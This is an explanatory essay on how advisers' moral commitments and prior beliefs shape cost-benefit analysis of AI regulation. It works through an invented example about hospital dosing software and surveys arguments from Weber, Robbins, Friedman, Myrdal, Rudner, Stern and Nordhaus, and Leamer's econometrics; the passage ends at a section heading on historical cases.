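# How advisers' moral commitments shape economic analysis of AI regulation

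## How an economic assessment of a regulation is made

To judge a rule by cost-benefit analysis, an analyst estimates its probable gains and losses, puts both in money and compares them. Governments use this method for rules on air pollution, workplace hazards and cars, and economists now apply it to rules for artificial intelligence. Most of the numbers that go into it are forecasts or judgments, so two competent economists can assess the same rule without arithmetic errors and still give opposite advice. Economists' moral and political views can affect these forecasts and judgments. Following an assessment from start to finish helps show where this can happen.

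In the United States, the agency that proposes a rule also assesses it. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* traces this duty to Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, oversees the assessments and issues the instructions for them, known as Circular A-4. The duty applies chiefly to rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, according to OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of answers to agencies' questions. A 2025 order extended White House review to independent agencies, according to *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, an approving report by Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation. Think tanks, trade associations, consultants and campaign groups also publish their own assessments. Graham and Noe (2026),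 in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, point out that presidents of both parties have wanted such analysis.

### From the baseline to the net result

An economic assessment begins with a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2024), explains baselines at length in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*. Comparing the year before a rule with the year after it does not isolate the rule's effect, because markets, technology and other laws change in the meantime. The baseline includes precautions that firms would take anyway, so the analyst does not count their costs or benefits as effects of the rule. Suppose a law requires AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. For developers who already test, the law adds only the cost of the extra tests. The analyst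 has to guess how much testing they would still do in five years without the law.

Agencies sometimes need more than one baseline. When EPA repealed a rule in 2019 that defined which waters federal law protects, it used several because nobody knew how many states would go on protecting those waters themselves. But an older review of 72 American rules by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, found four assessments with no clear baseline and 15 in which the agency seemed to assert one without evidence.

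The analyst next estimates coverage, the share of firms or systems to which the rule applies. A law on AI models above a certain size might cover a handful of developers or several hundred, depending on the size threshold and how fast models grow. The analyst must also decide whose gains and losses count, which economists call standing. EPA notes that the most inclusive answer is everyone the rule may affect, wherever and whenever they live. In practice, analysts usually count the costs to regulated firms, whoever owns them, and the benefits to people inside the country. EPA asks only that analysts who count a group's costs also count its benefits.

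Compliance cost is what the covered firms spend to obey the rule beyond the baseline. An engineer can estimate the price of a filter or a test, but firms may instead redesign the product, move or leave the market. Costs often fall as firms gain experience, but EPA warns against assuming a constant rate of improvement, because even a small one compounds over the years into implausible savings. The agency is just as wary of claims that a rule will save firms money. Most firms would already have adopted a measure that paid for itself, so an analyst who reports such savings must show why they had not. Trebbi and Zhang found that the percentage firms spend on compliance rises with the size of the establishment up to about 500 employees and then falls, so a figure taken from very large firms can be misleading for mid-sized ones.

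Not every firm obeys a regulation. A firm that thinks only of money compares the cost of obeying with the expected loss from disobeying, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. If obeying costs $1 million a year, inspectors catch one offender in ten and the penalty is $5 million, the expected loss is $500,000 and disobeying is cheaper. To make obeying cheaper, the government would have to raise the penalty above $10 million or catch more than one offender in five. This is a rough guide, because real firms also care about their reputation and about the law for its own sake.

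EPA normally analyses a case in which everybody complies, and adds other cases where there is evidence for them. For a 2008 rule on lead paint in renovation work, it assumed 75% compliance, based on the construction industry's record with earlier safety rules. *Next Generation Compliance* (2022), a book on environmental rules, argues that non-compliance is worse than people think and that EPA's guidance reinforces this misperception.

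A rule's benefits are the harms it prevents, measured against the same baseline. The basic estimate of deaths prevented is the number of people exposed multiplied by the reduction in each person's risk. If a rule lowers the yearly risk of death by one in 200,000 for 1.4 million people, it prevents seven deaths a year on average. The assessment should also include side effects, both good and bad. EPA tells its analysts to spend equal effort on costs and benefits and to describe in words whatever they cannot measure.

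Then the analyst must express deaths and dollars in one unit. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, the dollar value placed on preventing one expected death, which is about $10 million in US practice. It reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person. For example, if each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

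In January 2026, in a rule on gas turbines, EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two major air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. According to a law firm's note, Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency reasoned that the money figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, and it would leave them out while it looked for better techniques. It would still quantify emissions, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would go on considering lives saved (ABC News, 2026). An opinion piece in Mother Jones, *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul our air* (2026), disputes Zeldin's claim. It reports that the agency no longer estimates the number of lives saved, and that it has since extended the practice to rules on vehicles, power plants and wood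 products.

Leaving a benefit blank is not formally the same as valuing it at zero, but it still adds nothing to the total, while the costs are counted. This is why people who favour strict rules were not the only ones to object. The research institute Resources for the Future called the agency's arguments unsupported in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually sceptical of regulation, also criticised the omission in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, called a zero value for lives saved "unprecedented" in comments published by Newsday.

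A regulation's costs often come before its benefits, so the analyst's last step is to adjust for time. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the analyst gives future amounts less weight, and a high rate makes harms decades away count for little. At 3% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $74 today, and at 7% about $51. Circular A-4 requires agencies to show results at both rates, according to OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

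The net result is the sum, over all the years in which the rule has effects, of each year's benefits minus that year's costs, with later years discounted. In symbols:

NB = Σₜ (V × Dₜ + Oₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

NB is the net benefit, t is the number of years from now, and r is the discount rate. Dₜ is the number of deaths the rule prevents in year t, V is the value of a statistical life, and Oₜ is the money value of any other benefits that year. Cₜ is the cost in year t beyond the baseline, including government spending on enforcement. If NB is positive, the rule's benefits exceed its costs, and economists normally advise adopting it unless an alternative does better.

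Often one of these numbers is missing. The analyst can then use break-even analysis, which calculates how large the missing number must be for the rule to repay its cost. When preventing deaths is the only benefit and every year looks the same, the number of deaths the rule must prevent each year is the yearly cost divided by V. Readers can then judge whether the rule could plausibly prevent that many, even though nobody has been able to estimate the true figure. EPA recommends the method when only one important number is missing. When two are missing, many combinations break even, and it is hard to say which of them matter.

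### An invented example

The following rule and all its figures are invented. A government proposes to require companies that sell AI software for recommending drug doses in hospitals to test it in set ways and build in certain safeguards. The rule covers 200 companies, and full compliance costs each of them $500,000 a year, or $100 million in all. The companies already spend 40% of this on measures the rule would require, so the added cost is $60 million a year. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the rule breaks even at six deaths prevented a year.

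An economist estimates that the added measures would prevent seven. The benefit is $70 million and the net benefit is $10 million a year, so the economist advises adopting the rule. Costs and benefits occur in the same years, so the discount rate cannot make the net benefit negative. The government's own spending is small enough to ignore.

Now alter one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Added cost | Deaths prevented | Value per death | Net benefit | Advice |
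|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $60m | 7 | $10m | +$10m | Adopt |
| Companies would add the best safeguard anyway | $50m | 4 | $10m | −$10m | Reject |
| The riskiest companies ignore the rule | $45m | 4 | $10m | −$5m | Reject |
| Lower value of life | $60m | 7 | $8m | −$4m | Reject |

The choice of baseline can reverse the result of an assessment. A colleague thinks that hospitals will soon refuse to buy software without an automatic limit on doses. That safeguard costs $10 million a year and accounts for three of the seven deaths prevented. If companies would add it without the rule, neither its cost nor its benefit counts toward the rule, and what remains costs more than it is worth. The result reverses because the part companies would adopt anyway is cheap and effective. If the costs and the deaths prevented had shrunk in the same proportion, the net benefit would have been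 smaller but still positive. An analyst could also get a reversal by mistake, by charging the rule with the full $100 million while crediting it with only the seven extra deaths prevented. Costs and benefits must be measured against the same baseline.

Compliance works in a similar way. If a random quarter of the companies ignored the rule, costs would fall to $45 million and deaths prevented to 5.25, leaving a net benefit of $7.5 million, so the advice would not change. It changes in the table because the quarter who ignore the rule are the careless companies, whose software does the most harm. EPA notes that non-compliance is less likely to change the sign of the result when it has no systematic connection with costs. If the companies that disobeyed were instead the ones for which obeying was unusually expensive, costs would fall faster than benefits and the rule would look better than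 it did at the start. The analyst therefore has to say which companies would not comply, as well as how many.

The rule fails if the value of a life is set below about $8.6 million, which is $60 million divided by seven. EPA calls such a figure a switch point and encourages analysts to report it so that readers can see how far an assumption can move before the advice changes.

### What an adviser brings to the work

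People who suspect an assessment of bias often confuse the adviser's moral commitments with their policy preferences. A moral commitment is a settled view of what is right or what matters, held before the analysis begins. An adviser might believe, for instance, that preventing deaths comes before profit, or that the state should let hospitals and software companies make their own agreements about risk. A policy preference is a wish that a particular rule pass or fail. Outsiders who infer the preference from the commitment can easily be wrong. Someone who puts liberty first may favour a rule requiring tests of hospital dosing software because patients do not choose the software that treats them, while someone who puts preventing deaths first may oppose it because they expect the tests to keep good software out of hospitals and lead to more deaths.

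That expectation is a prior belief, which is what an analyst thinks the facts are before seeing the data. Evidence can correct a prior belief, but it is much less able to change a moral commitment, since a count of deaths cannot by itself show that safety matters more than liberty. Much disagreement that looks moral may be about facts. Two economists who give deaths the same weight will still disagree about the dosing rule if one has spent a career watching firms cut corners and the other watching regulators exaggerate.

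A financial interest is money or employment that depends on the outcome, such as a fee from a software company, a grant from a campaign group whose donors want the rule, or the prospect of a job at the agency that would enforce it. It can influence an adviser who has no convictions. A paid adviser may also sincerely believe every figure, and an unpaid one may be more partisan, so a declaration of fees omits much of what could bias an adviser.

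### Choosing a value and bending an estimate

Moral commitments have a legitimate place in some parts of an assessment, because somebody has to decide how much weight to give a prevented death against a dollar of cost. Studies of what people pay to avoid small risks inform that decision, but they cannot establish that such payments are the right measure, or whether people who live abroad or are not yet born should count. Leaving deaths out of the sum is also a choice, since it gives them a weight of zero.

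The number of companies that the dosing rule covers is a factual question, whatever anyone thinks of the rule. Suppose an adviser who dislikes the rule reads its definitions broadly and counts 300 companies instead of 200, by including hospitals that merely buy the software. The added cost rises from $60 million to $90 million, the deaths prevented stay at seven, and a gain of $10 million becomes a loss of $20 million. An adviser who likes the rule might read the same definitions narrowly, count 100 companies and report a gain of $40 million. Neither adviser is necessarily lying. Legal definitions are often vague enough to allow several readings, and an adviser can easily stop looking after finding one that suits them. Their moral view then affects the estimate in a way that readers cannot see.

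One way to tell an assessment's moral inputs from its factual ones is to ask whether a change in the adviser's moral views would be a good reason to revise them. It would be a good reason to revise the weight on a death, but not the count of companies.

This test is hard to apply to choices that mix fact and value, such as the discount rate, over which American administrations have disagreed. In 2023, under President Biden, OMB revised Circular A-4, lowering the rate and widening the range of effects that agencies could count. According to *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), an article in The Regulatory Review, the changes generally made the method more favourable to regulation. The article is equally critical of the first Trump administration, whose requirements for new rules ignored benefits.

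The groups that campaigned over the revision judged it partly by the rules it would let through. Public Citizen (2023), which campaigns for stronger regulation, wrote that a high discount rate "puts a thumb on the scale against strong regulations" and backed a rate of 1.7% in place of 3%. It also gave a reason that an opponent could check, which was that repeating the 2003 calculation with current data gave 1.7%. When the second Trump administration withdrew the revision in January 2025, the conservative group CPAC welcomed the decision, saying the revision had aimed to make regulation easier to impose. CPAC called the restored version objective, and it also argued openly that economic efficiency should come first, which is a moral commitment.

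Supporters and opponents of a rule can also exchange places, because governments repeal rules as well as make them. In its guidelines' chapter on costs, EPA (2024) notes that the line between a cost and a benefit is to some extent arbitrary, since what firms spend to comply with a rule becomes a saving when the government removes it. If the dosing rule were already law, repeal would save companies $60 million a year and lead to seven deaths, a net loss of $10 million. An economist who counted the deaths when the rule was up for adoption, but left them out as too uncertain when it was up for repeal, would have changed the method to fit the policy, as would one who counted the companies' costs in full at adoption and dismissed them at repeal.

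## Philosophical and statistical arguments on whether values can be kept out

Sorting the inputs of the dosing rule into moral and factual ones requires telling the two apart, and economists have argued for more than a century about whether anyone can. Hardly any denied that economists have moral commitments, but they disagreed about whether a careful economist could keep those commitments out of the results. In the 1980s econometricians, who specialise in the statistical methods of economics, added a reason for doubt that applies even when economists are careful and honest.

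### Separating facts from values

The German social scientist Max Weber argued for separating facts from values in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy*, published in 1904, when he and his coeditors took charge of a journal on social policy. He held that empirical science cannot determine what people should do. It can establish whether a given means will achieve their end, what side effects it will have, and what they would have to sacrifice to achieve it. It can also show whether their aims contradict one another. The choice itself is a matter of conscience for the person who acts. An economist who followed this advice on the dosing rule would report that it prevents seven deaths a year and costs $60 million, and would leave the government to decide whether preventing those deaths justifies the cost.

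Weber did not expect scholars to find it easy to keep value judgments out of their analysis. He wrote that unadmitted value judgments had long affected scientific argument, even on plain questions of cause and effect, because scholars interpreted evidence according to whether it helped or hurt their ideals. He also accepted that values influence which questions scholars ask. He denied that an adviser becomes objective by settling on a compromise between the parties, because he thought a middle course was no more scientific than an extreme one.

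In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, Weber also warned that a lecturer can press a preference with special force by "letting the facts speak for themselves". He found openly passionate lecturers, such as the historian Heinrich von Treitschke, easier to tolerate because students could hear the passion and allow for it, a cue that readers of a cost-benefit table don't get.

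The British economist Lionel Robbins made the separation of economics from ethics part of his definition of economics. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) wrote that economics deals with "ascertainable facts" and ethics with "valuations and obligations", and that no argument can lead from one to the other. He gave the example of a tariff on imported wheat. If a country's only aim is to satisfy consumers as fully as possible, an economist may call the tariff uneconomical, because it makes them poorer. If the country wants a secure food supply in wartime, the economist can object only by showing that there is a cheaper way to get it.

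Robbins thought that keeping value judgments out of economic science would help people to agree. He imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would never agree on whether it is moral to charge interest, but they could probably agree on what happens when the state regulates interest rates, perhaps with Lenin dissenting. Later economists have sometimes taken Robbins to mean that they should stay out of policy. Colander disagrees in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, arguing that Robbins wanted value judgments out of the science but thought that applied policy work must include them.

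In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the American economist Milton Friedman judged that disinterested people in the West disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences, and only rarely because they hold different basic values. He gave the minimum wage as an example. Both sides want the low-paid to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise poor people's incomes without putting many of them out of work, while opponents predict that it will put enough people out of work to make poverty worse. Friedman thought most of the quarrel would disappear if the two sides agreed on the prediction, though some differences over social and political effects might remain.

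If Friedman was right, better data should gradually bring advisers together whatever their moral commitments. But he also wrote that both laymen and experts are tempted to fit their factual conclusions to their values and to reject findings whose implications they dislike. This makes his claim hard to test, because two advisers who disagree about a prediction may have first disagreed about what matters. Still, he treated it as a factual claim that evidence could overturn.

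Robbins had used the minimum wage as an example twenty years before Friedman. He treated it as settled that a minimum wage reduces employment, as an elementary deduction confirmed by British experience since the First World War, and he complained that economists who mentioned it were accused of bias against the poor. Friedman presented the same proposition as one of two rival predictions, and economists still argue about it. Even if the line between fact and value is clear in logic, economists can misjudge which of their beliefs are established facts.

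The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal eventually concluded that economics could not be separated from values. In a 1930 book he argued that economists had slipped political ideals into concepts they presented as neutral. He still believed then that removing those ideals would leave a neutral science, but by the 1950s he called this belief naive. He argued that researchers must ask a question before they collect any facts, and that what they ask depends on what they care about. His remedy was to state the values at the outset, in concrete terms, so that readers could see which ones had guided the work. *An American Dilemma*, his 1944 study of race relations in the United States, took as its stated premises the ideals of liberty and equality that Americans themselves professed. Modern disclosure rules for advisers draw partly on the same idea.

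Weber and Myrdal disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Both thought that scholars choose their questions according to their values and should state those values openly. But Weber insisted that once the question is fixed, a correct proof must convince even a reader from another culture who rejects the author's ideals. Myrdal came to doubt that knowledge could be that independent of valuations.

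Myrdal's remedy works best when readers can undo the author's choice. A reader who thinks $10 million is too much to spend on preventing a death can put $8 million into the dosing example and see the rule fail. But if the adviser who counted 300 companies instead of 200 had declared that liberty comes first, readers would have reason to doubt the count without knowing how many companies to subtract.

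### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that values enter even factual conclusions. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Everybody would demand much stronger evidence about the drug. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000.

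A little arithmetic shows how this affects advice. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the benefits of the dosing rule exceed its costs. Let A be the harm done by adopting the rule if it is a bad one, and B the harm done by rejecting it if it is a good one. Adopting the rule does less expected harm than rejecting it when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means when

p > A / (A + B)

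If adopting a bad rule and rejecting a good one are equally bad mistakes, a rule should be adopted when it is more than 50% likely to be good. If rejecting a good rule is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, and if adopting a bad one is four times as bad, it rises to 80%. Two advisers who agree that the probability is 40% can therefore give opposite advice without either misreading the evidence. The usual statistical convention, which allows a 5% chance of declaring an effect where there is none, is a fixed way of trading off the same two kinds of mistake. In a small study, following it limits false alarms but often means missing real dangers.

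The best objection came from another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, in 1956. He argued that scientists can report how probable hypotheses are, without accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decision to others. He added that scientists cannot set the right standard of evidence because they do not know how people will use the result. A batch of vaccine that is safe enough for animals may not be safe enough for children. Jeffrey's division of labour suits a government well. An adviser can report a probability of 40%, and a minister who answers to voters can decide how bad each mistake would be. This is a good reason for advisers to publish probabilities rather than bare recommendations.

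Rudner anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 40% is to accept a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is, and someone has to decide that enough checking has been done to justify 40% rather than 30% or 50%. A defender of Jeffrey can say that the analyst should report a range wide enough that no reasonable person would dispute it, and the philosopher Gregor Betz has defended this kind of hedging. But such a range may run from 10% to 80%, from which the minister would learn very little.

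Douglas's answer to Jeffrey is harder to rebut, because it concerns decisions that analysts make well before they have a probability to report. Her best-known case is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. Classifying a borderline slide as cancerous raises the risk of regulating a harmless dose, while classifying it as non-cancerous raises the risk of permitting a dangerous one. Any probability that a statistician later calculates depends on these decisions. An analyst of the dosing rule would face the same problem with hospital records. If the software recommended too high a dose for a patient who was already dying, the analyst must decide whether to count that as a death the rule would have prevented, and there may be hundreds of such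 cases.

Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence an analyst demands, but not to serve as reasons for believing that something is true. An analyst may count doubtful deaths because overlooking a danger would be worse than exaggerating it, but may not discard a study because its result would please the software companies. The rule is sensible, but outsiders will struggle to enforce it, since an analyst who follows it and one who breaks it might publish the same number. Outsiders can ask analysts to say how they classified the doubtful cases and to repeat the calculation with the opposite classification.

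### An ethical choice made in the open

Climate policy produced a dispute in which both sides showed their numbers. The British economist Nicholas Stern, in a review for his government in 2006, called for large and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who had built one of the first economic models of climate change, favoured modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. Much of the difference came from the discount rate. Both men could express theirs with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

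r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. Delta (δ) is the rate at which the analyst gives less weight to people's welfare merely because it comes later. Eta (η) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The formula includes ηg because people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar of harm will hurt them less.

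| | δ | η | g | Discount rate r | Present value of $1 of harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about 25 cents |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about half a cent |

By Stern's figures it is worth spending about fifty times as much today to prevent the same harm a century from now.

Stern defended his δ on moral grounds, arguing that a person's welfare counts equally whenever they are born and that the only good reason to discount it is that humanity might not survive to enjoy it. A rate of 0.1% a year implies a nearly 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century. Nordhaus replied that the parameters should fit observed interest rates and savings. He argued that money spent on cutting emissions could go into other investments, which may leave future people better off if they earn 5.5%. When he put Stern's parameters into his own model, the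 recommended near-term carbon price rose about tenfold. When he kept δ close to zero but raised η to 3 to match market returns again, the model's recommendations were once more close to his original ones.

Nordhaus presented his approach as observation, but using market returns to measure what people owe their descendants is also a moral choice, since the descendants take no part in the market. Both men's rates also depended on their growth forecasts, which were prior beliefs that their ethics did not require. If Nordhaus had expected growth of 1.3%, as Stern did, his rate would have been 4.1% and the dollar of future harm would have been worth 1.8 cents today, nearly four times his figure.

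A moral commitment to future people also does not necessarily lead to a low discount rate. The economist Partha Dasgupta agreed with Stern about δ but thought Stern's η gave too little weight to inequality between rich and poor. He pointed out that in a simple model where investments return 4%, Stern's two values imply that the present generation should save 97.5% of its output.

The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus remains a good model of how to disagree about values. A reader who rejected either economist's ethics could change one figure and recalculate, partly because the formula has only three inputs. But economists who estimate the effect of a law from past data may make hundreds of choices, most of which never appear in print.

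### Why more data do not settle the choice of model

In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), the American econometrician Edward Leamer explained why those hidden choices matter so much. He began with a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, and concludes that bird droppings increase yields. Another farmer uses the same data to conclude that moderate shade increases yields, and the data cannot show which of them is right.

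Leamer then put the problem in terms of a regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding other listed factors constant. Suppose the true relationship on each plot of land is

Y = α + βF + γL + U

where Y is the yield, F the amount of fertiliser, L the amount of light, and U everything else. The farmer wants to know β, the effect of an extra unit of fertiliser, and has not measured the light. If plots that get an extra unit of fertiliser also tend to get r₁ extra units of light, a regression that leaves out light will estimate β + γr₁ instead of β. The extra term is a bias. It would be zero if the farmer had assigned the fertiliser at random by a perfect method, because light would then have no connection with fertiliser.

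With data that nobody randomised, the bias is unknown. Leamer treated it as a number drawn from a distribution centred on zero, since the researcher may not know which way it runs, and called the spread of that distribution M. The uncertainty of the estimate then has two parts:

total variance = S + M

S is the sampling uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of plots, and it shrinks as the farmer adds more. M is the uncertainty about the specification, meaning the choice of data, variables and statistical model, and it stays the same however many plots the farmer adds. The data contain no information about M, so the researcher has to judge its size.

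Suppose, for illustration, that sampling alone gives an estimate a typical error of 4, and misspecification a typical error of 3. The total error is 5, because the variances add (16 + 9 = 25). With a hundred times as much data, the sampling error falls to 0.4, but the total falls only to about 3. A researcher who reports 0.4, the figure the standard formulas give, claims far more precision than the study has. Leamer compared this to a room full of volunteers measuring the thickness of a coin with rulers. Adding three more rooms of volunteers halves the calculated error, but a micrometer would be a better way to get an accurate answer.

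Leamer wrote that, in practice, economists fit many models, sometimes thousands, and publish one or a few that please them. The usual measures of reliability assume that the researcher chose the model before seeing the results, so they lose their meaning after such a search. Friedman had acknowledged the underlying problem thirty years earlier, writing that any evidence consistent with one hypothesis is consistent with infinitely many, and that the choice between them is to some extent arbitrary. He relied on simplicity and fruitfulness to guide that choice. Leamer wanted researchers to publish how their answers change as the assumptions change.

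### Executions and murders

To show what such a mapping would look like, Leamer examined whether the death penalty deters murder, a question on which Americans had strong moral feelings. He used a study by his student Walter McManus of murder rates in 44 US states in 1950. A simple regression with all the variables included implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7.

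Leamer then imagined researchers with five outlooks on what causes murder. Each researcher always keeps the variables they consider important in the regression, but may drop, keep or combine the other, doubtful variables in any proportions. For each outlook, Leamer calculated the lowest and highest estimates that any treatment of the doubtful variables could produce, a method he called extreme bounds analysis. Negative numbers in the table are murders prevented by each execution, and positive numbers are extra murders.

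| Outlook | Variables always kept | Variables treated as doubtful | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | Economic and social | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximiser | Punishment and economic | Social | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye for an eye | Executions | Nearly everything else | −28.66 | +1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | Punishment and social | −25.59 | +12.37 |
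| Crime of passion | Economic and social | Punishment | −17.32 | +4.10 |

The right winger and the rational maximiser always find that executions deter murder, however they treat the doubtful variables. The other three can find either that executions prevent deaths or that they lead to more deaths, perhaps by brutalising society. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe. He added that he had not addressed the possibility that states adopt the death penalty because they have many murders.

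The bleeding heart's range is the widest of the five and extends lower than the right winger's, so a researcher with this outlook could choose to report a large deterrent effect. The outlook limits which results a researcher can report, and something else, possibly a moral commitment, determines which of them the researcher chooses. Leamer's labels are a little misleading because they sound like political positions, but most of them stand for prior beliefs about why people kill. Someone may think that murder comes from poverty and still favour executing murderers as a matter of justice.

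McManus published his own version of the argument in 1985. According to *Facts or Ideology* (Gerritzen and Kirchgässner, 2013), he used Bayesian statistics, which combine prior beliefs with data, to show how selective perception could produce the conflicting findings. When respectable methods lead to contradictory results, researchers tend to choose the ones that fit what they already think and then look for strong arguments to support them. McManus did not accuse them of shirking, and a researcher could do this sincerely. He also doubted that the problem would go away while economists kept estimating a single equation for murder.

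### Objections to extreme bounds

Other econometricians accepted much of Leamer's criticism but rejected his solution. McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985), in *What Will Take the Con out of Econometrics?*, called his prescriptions inappropriate. They proved that the extreme bounds depend on a standard statistic that researchers already use to decide whether to delete variables, so the bounds add no information to what older methods provide. They also argued that the method is arbitrary, as selective reporting is. That seems fair, because the range depends on which variables the researcher labels doubtful, and a researcher who wants a narrow range can label only a few. McAleer and Veall (1989), in *How Fragile Are Fragile Inferences?*, returned to the 1950 murder data and estimated how precisely the bounds themselves were known. They found some so imprecise that they advised caution about calling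 the deterrence findings fragile.

Isaac Ehrlich made the most direct defence of deterrence. His 1975 article had started the modern debate with an estimate that each execution might prevent up to eight murders. In *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis* (1999), Ehrlich and Liu applied Leamer's extreme bounds analysis to well-known models of consumer demand, production and investment in education, and used the results to show what they saw as flaws inherent in the method. They argued that economic theory should guide the choice of variables to vary. When they chose variables this way, their analysis of similar data supported deterrence.

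They were right that a test which lets researchers drop any variable, however essential, will make almost everything look fragile. A study of the demand for bread that leaves out people's incomes is a bad study, and its results are no evidence against a good one. But their remedy relies heavily on theory to choose the variables, and theory is part of what people disagree about. The economic theory of crime assumes that potential murderers weigh up the likely punishment. A sociologist who doubts this will not be reassured that the variables were chosen using that theory.

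Later research gives some support to both sides of that exchange. Newer studies use much more data, following states or counties over many years. Durlauf, Fu and Navarro (2011), in *Capital Punishment and Deterrence*, describe a dispute over one such dataset, covering 3,054 counties from 1977 to 1996. One team calculated from it that each execution saves a net 17 lives. John Donohue and Justin Wolfers showed that the result could reverse if they relaxed one statistical assumption or left out Texas and California. Members of the original team answered that most of the specifications they had tried showed deterrence. Durlauf and colleagues think this kind of exchange is unproductive, because "most specifications" has no statistical meaning unless each specification is given a probability. An earlier group that included Durlauf had averaged the rival models' estimates, weighting each model by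 its probability. The average suggested that executions save lives, but the estimates varied too much for the group to draw a firm conclusion.

Gerritzen and Kirchgässner also examined 102 papers on the death penalty published between 1975 and 2011. A significant deterrent effect was reported in 34, while 53 found the evidence absent or too weak to justify executions and 15 reached no conclusion. The authors' profession was a statistically significant predictor of the result, with economists more likely than lawyers and other social scientists to report deterrence, but the type of data and the statistical method were not. This fits McManus's account, but it does not show that moral commitments were responsible, because Gerritzen and Kirchgässner did not measure what any author thought about the morality of execution. In an earlier article, Kirchgässner suggested that economists believe in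 incentives more than other social scientists do, which is a prior belief about how people behave.

In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that existing research could not show whether the death penalty raises, lowers or has no effect on the murder rate. It recommended that policymakers stop using the studies to judge that effect. The Supreme Court had cited Ehrlich's article in 1976, when it allowed executions to resume.

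### Better research design

The labour economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke agree in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010) that much of the work Leamer criticised was not credible, but they give his remedy little credit for the improvement since. They mainly credit better research design, which means finding situations in which chance, or something close to it, decides who is subject to a policy.

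Angrist and Pischke use Ehrlich's 1975 article as an example of what was missing. Ehrlich had 35 yearly observations for the United States as a whole. He knew that murder rates might affect executions as well as the other way round, and he tried to correct for this with a technique that requires something that influences executions but does not otherwise affect murders. He used past spending on police, total government spending, the size of the population and the proportion that was not white, but he did not explain why these were suitable. His critics at the time mostly argued with him about logarithms and the choice of years. Angrist and Pischke write that they would not have been satisfied even if his results had survived all the critics' checks.

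They prefer studies such as Angrist and Victor Lavy's work on class sizes in Israel, where schools may not put more than 40 pupils in a class. A year group of 39 usually stays in one large class, while a group of 41 is usually split into two small ones. The schools are probably alike in other ways, so a jump in test scores at that point is likely to come from the smaller classes. In Leamer's terms, r₁ is close to zero. The researcher can then add or drop other variables without changing the answer much, and so has little opportunity to pick a version that suits a moral commitment. For the death penalty, Donohue and Wolfers compared the United States with Canada over more than half a century. The two countries changed their laws on execution at different times, but their murder rates rose and fell roughly together, which suggests that the laws made little difference.

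Angrist and Pischke are less than generous to Leamer when they contrast their advice with his. He did tell economists to look for experiments and for new kinds of evidence once the uncertainty about specification outweighs the sampling uncertainty. He even calculated that averaging two studies halves M if their biases are equally uncertain and unrelated. But he left the search for such evidence to others and spent most of his article on sensitivity analysis. Angrist and Pischke mock what this can lead to by citing a researcher who ran two million regressions to explain economic growth and found that one of the most reliable predictors was the share of the population that was Confucian.

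A good research design measures what happened in one place and time, and Angrist and Pischke concede that applying its results to another setting is always speculative. They also concede that it measures effects only after the event, whereas a regulator deciding whether to allow two companies to merge needs a forecast, as does an adviser on a law that nobody has yet tried.

If a law covered only AI developers above a certain size, researchers could sometimes estimate its effects by comparing firms just above the threshold with firms just below it. This would require enough firms near the threshold, and those firms must not have arranged to be on one side. In Chile, which caps class sizes, Miguel Urquiola and Eric Verhoogen found that richer families were more likely to have children in the schools just past the cut-off, so the pupils on the two sides were not alike. AI developers would have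 at least as much reason to stay below a regulatory threshold.

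## Historical cases: alcohol prohibition, factory hours and tobacco taxes

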